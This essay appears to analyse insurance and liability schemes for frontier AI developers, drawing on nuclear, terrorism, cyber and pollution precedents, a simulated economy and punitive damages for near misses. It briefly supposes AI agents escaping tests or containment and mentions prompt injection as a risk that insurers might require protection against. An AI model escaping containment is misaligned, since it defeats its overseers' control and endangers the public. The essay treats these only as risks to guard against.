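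Price-Anderson seems to have limited moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays. Each reactor owner pays for the others' accidents, which gives it a reason to watch them. The blogger aashishreddy links this to the creation of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety inspector. But the institute began in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island, which was probably the bigger reason. Because their liability is capped, owners still don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents, but according to Trout and colleagues, the government has made a modest profit on the scheme.

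The AI industry could not easily copy the second layer of nuclear liability cover. Raising $13 billion takes $137 million from each of 95 reactors, but would take $2.6 billion from each of five developers.

### The terrorism programme

Under the American terrorism insurance programme, the government shares losses with insurers, who must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. After an attack that the government certifies as terrorism and that costs the industry more than $200 million, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance the programme covers. Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%. Neither has to pay for losses beyond $100 billion in a year.

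If an attack causes $50 billion of insured damage and the insurers involved collected $60 billion in premiums the year before, their deductible is $12 billion. They also pay 20% of the remaining $38 billion, or $7.6 billion, for a total of $19.6 billion. The government pays the other $30.4 billion and later recovers part of it through a surcharge on commercial policies.

The programme brought private insurers back to the market, but it charges them nothing in advance. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An insurer that expects the government to pay 80% of a large loss has less reason to limit how many buildings it covers in one city. The problem could be worse for AI, because a developer's choices affect whether its AI causes a disaster, whereas the owner of an office tower doesn't cause the attack on it.

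The deductible would also need a different design. If insurers collected $500 million a year for AI cover, a deductible of 20% of premiums would be only $100 million, and the government would start paying for fairly ordinary lawsuits. A fixed dollar threshold would avoid this.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same requirement for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would be rough, but the government would learn how much AI risk insurers already carry before deciding how much to take over.

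### A three-tier plan for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) combines these precedents in a plan that would require frontier developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the rare, extreme ones. The plan also draws on crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical malpractice, and Stetler presents it as a way to stabilise the market without "brittle regulation".

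The private and federal tiers follow Price-Anderson fairly closely, but the industry pool does not. Nuclear operators pool the losses that are too big for insurers, while Stetler's pool covers recurring losses, which private insurers can estimate and spread most easily. Unless the private policies are very large, the plan leaves a gap between ordinary losses and the point where the government steps in. It would probably work better if the pool covered losses above the private insurers' limits.

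The US federal flood insurance programme has charged many homeowners less than their risk warranted and has needed tens of billions of dollars in loans from the Treasury. A government that backed AI developers would also face pressure to keep its fees low, especially if it saw the developers as important to the economy.

Trout and colleagues want the government to get something in return for a backstop, such as security requirements, more openness or a premium. They also suggest that it give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models could help make weapons, because private evaluators can't run those tests. They argue that taxpayers are exposed anyway, because the government would have to help after a large enough disaster, so it may as well set the terms beforehand.

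### Who would pay for three losses

None of the layers above the private policies exists for AI yet. Suppose, though, that the law caps a developer's liability at $200 billion and arranges the cover like this:

- The developer pays the first $100 million.
- Insurers and reinsurers pay from there up to $1 billion, three times what OpenAI reportedly has.
- Investors in a catastrophe bond pay the next $500 million.
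- A mutual of five developers pays from $1.5 billion up to $20 billion, by calling on each member for up to $3.7 billion.
- The government pays from $20 billion up to $200 billion.

The table assumes that a court holds one developer liable and that everyone pays what they promised.

| Who pays | $2 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at fault | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
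| Insurers and reinsurers | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Bond investors | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Mutual | $0.5 billion | $18.5 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Government | – | $30 billion | $180 billion |
| Nobody has promised to pay | – | – | $800 billion |

The $2 billion loss is manageable. Each member of the mutual owes $100 million, and outside insurers and investors pay most of the bill.

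Of the $50 billion loss, the private layers pay $20 billion, about the level at which Trout and colleagues expect private markets to start struggling. Nearly all of that $20 billion comes from the developers' own promises, the least certain part of the arrangement. If the developer at fault went bankrupt, its $3.7 billion share would fall to the other members, the government or the victims.

The government could provide its layer much more cheaply than private companies could. If a $50 billion loss has a 1-in-200 chance each year and a $1 trillion loss a 1-in-1,000 chance, the layer's expected cost is $330 million a year, or $66 million per developer. Investors would want about $14 billion a year to set aside $180 billion at the 8% cost of capital used earlier. The government can borrow after the disaster instead of setting the money aside. But nobody knows those probabilities, so it could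 still charge far too little.

For the $1 trillion loss, the private layers together pay 2%. The $800 billion that nobody has promised to pay is about as much as all the reinsurance capital in the world. Congress could vote to pay it, and the country could probably borrow that much, since $1 trillion is only about 3% of a year's American output. The $10 trillion pandemic described earlier would cost a third of a year's output while the economy was shrinking. Many victims of either disaster might also live in other countries, and Congress might not include them.

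## Whether insurance makes AI developers more careful

In the last example, nobody had promised to pay $800 billion of the $1 trillion loss. Insurance can do much more good by preventing accidents that large than by paying for them. But it can also make accidents more likely, through the moral hazard described earlier.

### What cover takes away and what insurers can put back

Suppose a developer can afford any accident it causes and has a 1% chance each year of a $100 million judgment. A precaution that costs $300,000 a year would halve that chance, saving an average of $500,000 a year in judgments. An uninsured developer would buy the precaution, but one with full cover at a fixed premium would not, because the savings would go to its insurer.

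The insurer now gets the $500,000 a year that the precaution saves in expected losses. It can refuse to cover developers that don't take the precaution, or cut the premium by more than $300,000 for those that do. It also has to check that they take it, and if checking costs more than $200,000 a year, the precaution's net saving is gone. A deductible would also work, but only if the developer bore at least $60 million of the loss.

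In this example, the insurer can at most restore the care that its own policy removed. Insurance makes a developer more careful than it would be with no cover only if the developer's incentives were already flawed. If the founders believed the chance of a judgment was 0.1%, for instance, they would expect the precaution to save only $50,000 and would skip it. An insurer that priced the risk at 1% and offered a $400,000 discount for taking it would change their minds.

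*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) builds a general test on this idea. The first step is to assess how distorted a firm's incentives are without insurance, and the second is to assess whether insurers would do the work needed to correct them.

### Why developers may already take too little care

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that developers who couldn't pay for the harm they cause have too little to lose to be careful. Trout checked which developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could. In mid-2025 many start-ups couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic could only if investors put in more money. Anthropic has since sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so a judgment of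 that size is now much less likely to bankrupt it.

Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that developers' lack of money to pay damages is not the main problem, which reverses the emphasis of the 2024 paper on compulsory insurance. The conclusion depends on the size of the judgment. No developer could be relied on to pay $1 trillion in damages, but no insurer could cover that either.

Trout worries more about competition. Developers have a commercial reason to stop models from inventing facts, because customers notice. But research into rare disasters wins no customers, and a start-up that is losing money fears falling behind its rivals more than being sued over a catastrophe. Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. This evidence is suggestive, but it can't show how much more research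 would be worth paying for.

Safety research also helps rivals that didn't pay for it, so each developer has a reason to wait for somebody else to do it. Each developer keeps the savings from its own shortcuts, but a disaster at one would hurt them all. Founders of technology companies tend to be optimists, and a government that sees AI as vital to the economy might rescue their companies after an accident.

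An insurer that covered all the main developers would be better placed, because it wouldn't care which of them won the race and would profit from research that made any of them safer. But it would have little reason to fund entirely new kinds of AI that its customers don't yet sell.

### When insurers make the effort

The table shows what Trout thinks determines how hard insurers work to prevent losses, and how frontier AI developers compare.

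| | Insurers do more when | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | There are a few large ones, which are cheaper to inspect for each dollar of cover | Good: there are only a handful |
| Policy limits | They exceed about $100 million, according to people in the industry | Poor: few policies are that large |
| Losses | They are rare disasters, so the insurer can't wait and learn from claims | Mixed: the insurer may refuse to sell cover |
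| Law | Liability is strict and stable | Poor: courts have settled very little |
| Technology | It changes slowly | Poor |
| Insurer | It is a specialist or a mutual | Poor: developers have no mutual yet |
| Competition | One insurer dominates, so rivals can't poach customers it has made safer | Depends on the law |

Trout therefore sees a lot of room for improvement but little chance of it without a law, and favours requiring developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Developers could not meet this requirement through a captive (an insurance company owned by its customer), because the captive would share its owner's optimism.

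A serious drawback of a dominant insurer is that it can keep claims down by keeping safety standards low across the industry. Under negligence rules, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so the insurer might even oppose a safety improvement that made its other customers look careless. Strict liability removes that incentive because developers then pay for their accidents whatever their rivals do.

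### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability without making the companies' systems much safer. They base this on more than twenty years of experience with cyber insurance.

Cyber insurers usually assess a customer with a long questionnaire. The answers may show that a company uses multi-factor authentication, but not whether it is set up properly. Insurers have better methods, but many avoid them because customers and brokers dislike intrusive checks and can switch insurers. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may not get a lower premium.

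Many insurers require multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls, but they often lack good evidence about which controls work best. One reason is that lawyers now lead the response to incidents. Insurers bring them in early to make the findings harder for plaintiffs to obtain, and the lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. The insurer then lacks the information it needs to prevent the next incident.

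An insurer can be better off without a frank report on the causes of an AI accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the victims sue for $200 million. A frank report would raise their chance of winning from 30% to 50%, which would cost the insurer an average of $40 million, while the lessons in the report would save it only $10 million in later claims. If the developer were strictly liable, the victims would win with or without proof of carelessness, so the insurer would want the report for its lessons.

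The evidence on losses is less clear. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers' efforts were largely ineffective, citing 2019 and 2020, when a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many premiums. But Schwarcz and Wolff don't compare breaches at insured and uninsured firms. The German survey mentioned earlier does, and it offers some evidence that insurers' efforts help.

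Trout emphasises that cyber insurers have mostly made money. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. From 2015 to 2017, only about 5% of specialist insurers paid out more than they collected. Trout blames the pandemic for the bad years of 2020 and 2021, but this can't explain a surge that began in 2019. In any case, an insurer can make money by charging enough and excluding the worst losses, even if its customers become no safer.

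Trout argues more convincingly that an insurer that can't price a safeguard can still refuse to sell cover without it. For example, the insurer might require developers to protect their agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trout adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size and industry makes rapid expansion more expensive, which would help if developers are releasing products too fast, and that a government agency would struggle to judge the models too, because most of the experts work for the developers.

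Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators face many of the same difficulties, but regulators, unlike insurers, can order every company to report its incidents. They think the United States could have had compulsory reporting of cyber incidents twenty years earlier if officials hadn't relied on the private sector to collect the data.

The argument that insurance does little to make customers more careful is strongest for insurers with thousands of small customers. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on one developer could afford to send engineers instead of a questionnaire. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers American reactor owners, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants. Inspections would not stop lawyers from keeping incident findings secret, though, and AI developers have more reason to keep them secret than most cyber insurance customers because more money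 is at stake.

### Cars, pollution and nuclear power

Evidence from older kinds of insurance is mixed. Some American drivers let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. According to a study that Trout cites, these drivers were already safer than others, and became 30% safer still once monitored. American car insurers also paid for crash tests long before the government ran its own, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. However, another study found strong evidence that car insurance itself made drivers less careful.

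Insurers that covered employers against discrimination claims did worse. Researchers found that these insurers mostly coached customers on how to avoid lawsuits, and much less on how to treat staff fairly.

Pollution is the most useful comparison because studies have looked at both small and large losses. Cover for small, frequent pollution made firms less careful or only slightly more careful. Cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made firms more careful, which supports Trout's view that insurers do the most good with rare disasters. But tank leaks, though rare for any one owner, are common across a whole country, so insurers could learn which tanks were dangerous. They can't learn about AI catastrophes in this way because they have no past cases to study.

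Nuclear operators already had liability insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The insurance didn't prevent that accident, though it may have prevented others. After the accident, the industry set up an inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, now insures only owners who belong to the institute, and it uses the inspection results to set premiums.

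The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, but it once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the arrangement an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But it works alongside a regulator that can revoke licences, so insurance deserves only part of the credit.

### A simulated economy with and without AI insurance

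Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms in 11 industries over 300 days to test how insurance might affect firms that use AI. Every three days, firms could decide whether to use AI from one of four vendors and whether to insure against its mistakes. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, made the firms' decisions. The losses came from an AI agent's mistakes on office tasks, such as tidying folders and updating records.

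The researchers ran the economy three times with insurance and three times without, using the same firms and the same task failures.

| Average of three runs | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Total capital | $105.6 million | $107.7 million |
| Claimable AI losses that firms bore | $4.6 million | $3.1 million |
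| Claims that insurers paid | – | $4.7 million |

Insurance made firms more willing to use AI and helped them survive its mistakes. But losses in the last two rows total $7.8 million with insurance, about two thirds more than without it, because firms adopted AI earlier and in greater numbers and so had more accidents. The extra productivity more than covered the cost, and none of the harm fell on outsiders. The comparison would be different for an AI that could harm them.

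Yuan and colleagues deliberately left moral hazard out of their simulation, so it can't show whether insurance makes firms careful. A firm's premium depended on recent losses in its industry, its vendor's risk rating, its reliance on AI and its size, so a firm that checked its AI's work would have paid the same as one that didn't. The part of the premium that covers claims was about 77% higher for customers of the riskiest vendor than for those of the safest. In a real market that difference might reward safer developers, but the simulated vendors could not change how safe their products were.

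Within the narrow range of premiums tested, price had little effect on adoption. Insurance still raised adoption by about 7 percentage points when all premiums were about 10% higher or lower, although at the higher price it no longer prevented any bankruptcies. Firms paid $7.8 million in premiums for $4.7 million of claims, a loading of about 66%. Cover for an AI catastrophe could cost many times the expected claims, so the simulation provides little evidence about that market.

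Other assumptions matter more. When no insurance was on sale, the simulated firms gave their neighbours' use of AI 20% less weight as evidence that it was worth adopting, so part of the rise in adoption followed from that assumption. Insurers also paid valid claims immediately, before the program checked whether a firm was bankrupt, whereas a real liability claim can take years.

The researchers also tested firms that followed fixed decision rules instead of a language model. In the same insured market, only 41% of the rule-based firms ended up with cover, compared with 82% of the firms run by the language model. The rule-based firms had an adoption rate of 75.8%, and an average of 4.7 went bankrupt, which is no better than the language model's firms did without insurance. The benefit of insurance therefore depends heavily on how readily firms buy it.

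### Whether the same precautions prevent the worst losses

Weil's case for compulsory insurance depends on precautions against insurable losses also reducing uninsurable ones. Suppose a developer has a $1 billion policy. Ordinary accidents cost its insurer $50 million a year, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe that would use up the policy. The table shows how much three precautions would save if each cut the risks it affects by a fifth.

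| Precaution | Risks it affects | Yearly saving for the insurer | Yearly saving for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the model's factual claims | Ordinary accidents | $10 million | None |
| Stronger containment of agents | Both | $10.2 million | $200 million |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Catastrophe | $0.2 million | $200 million |

If each precaution cost $5 million a year, the insurer would ask for the first two but not the third. Containment fits Weil's argument, but the insurer would undervalue even that, and would not ask for it if it cost $30 million. A developer with a small safety team might also move people from blocking weapons to checking facts, since only fact-checking would lower its premium, and insurance would then make the catastrophe more likely.

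Trout similarly argues that although no insurer can cover extinction, precautions against lesser catastrophes should also reduce that risk where the two have common causes. This argument is more plausible, because an insurer that covers only catastrophes would not focus on chatbot errors. But with a $2 billion policy, blocking help with weapons would save the insurer an average of just $0.4 million a year. It would probably demand the precaution only if it feared that a single $2 billion claim would ruin it.

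### Damages after a near miss

Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, equal to the harm that the developer could not pay for multiplied by the chance that the near miss would have become a catastrophe. For the $50 billion developer and the $1 trillion loss, the unpaid harm is $950 billion.

| Chance that the near miss would have become a catastrophe | Award |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $950 million |
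| 1 in 100 | $9.5 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $47.5 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $95 billion |

The developer can't pay the award for the catastrophe itself, so the scheme works only if there are at least 19 near misses for every catastrophe. An agent that keeps escaping from tests might cause that many near misses, but a model that helps somebody start a pandemic might cause none.

The court would also have to choose a row. Nobody knows whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would turn into a catastrophe one time in 100 or one time in a million. The court should use a lower probability for a developer that contains its agents well, because otherwise the developer would get no reward for containment that stops a near miss from getting worse.

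American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Judges may consider the harm the plaintiff could have suffered, but nearly all of a $1 trillion loss would fall on other people. Legislators would probably have to create a new penalty.

The habits that Schwarcz and Wolff describe in cyber insurance show how developers could hide near misses. The Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim, but an escape that never leaves the developer's own computers may appear only in its own records. They note that California's 2025 law on reporting AI risks limits penalties to $1 million even for major incidents, while hiding one near miss could save $9.5 billion. If only half of near misses were discovered, the award would have to double to have the same effect, which would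 give developers even more reason to hide them.

Where the law lets insurers cover punitive damages, they would have a strong reason to prevent near misses and an equally strong reason to help keep them secret. The proposal to award punitive damages for near misses therefore first needs a duty to report them, with penalties large enough that hiding one costs more than the award.
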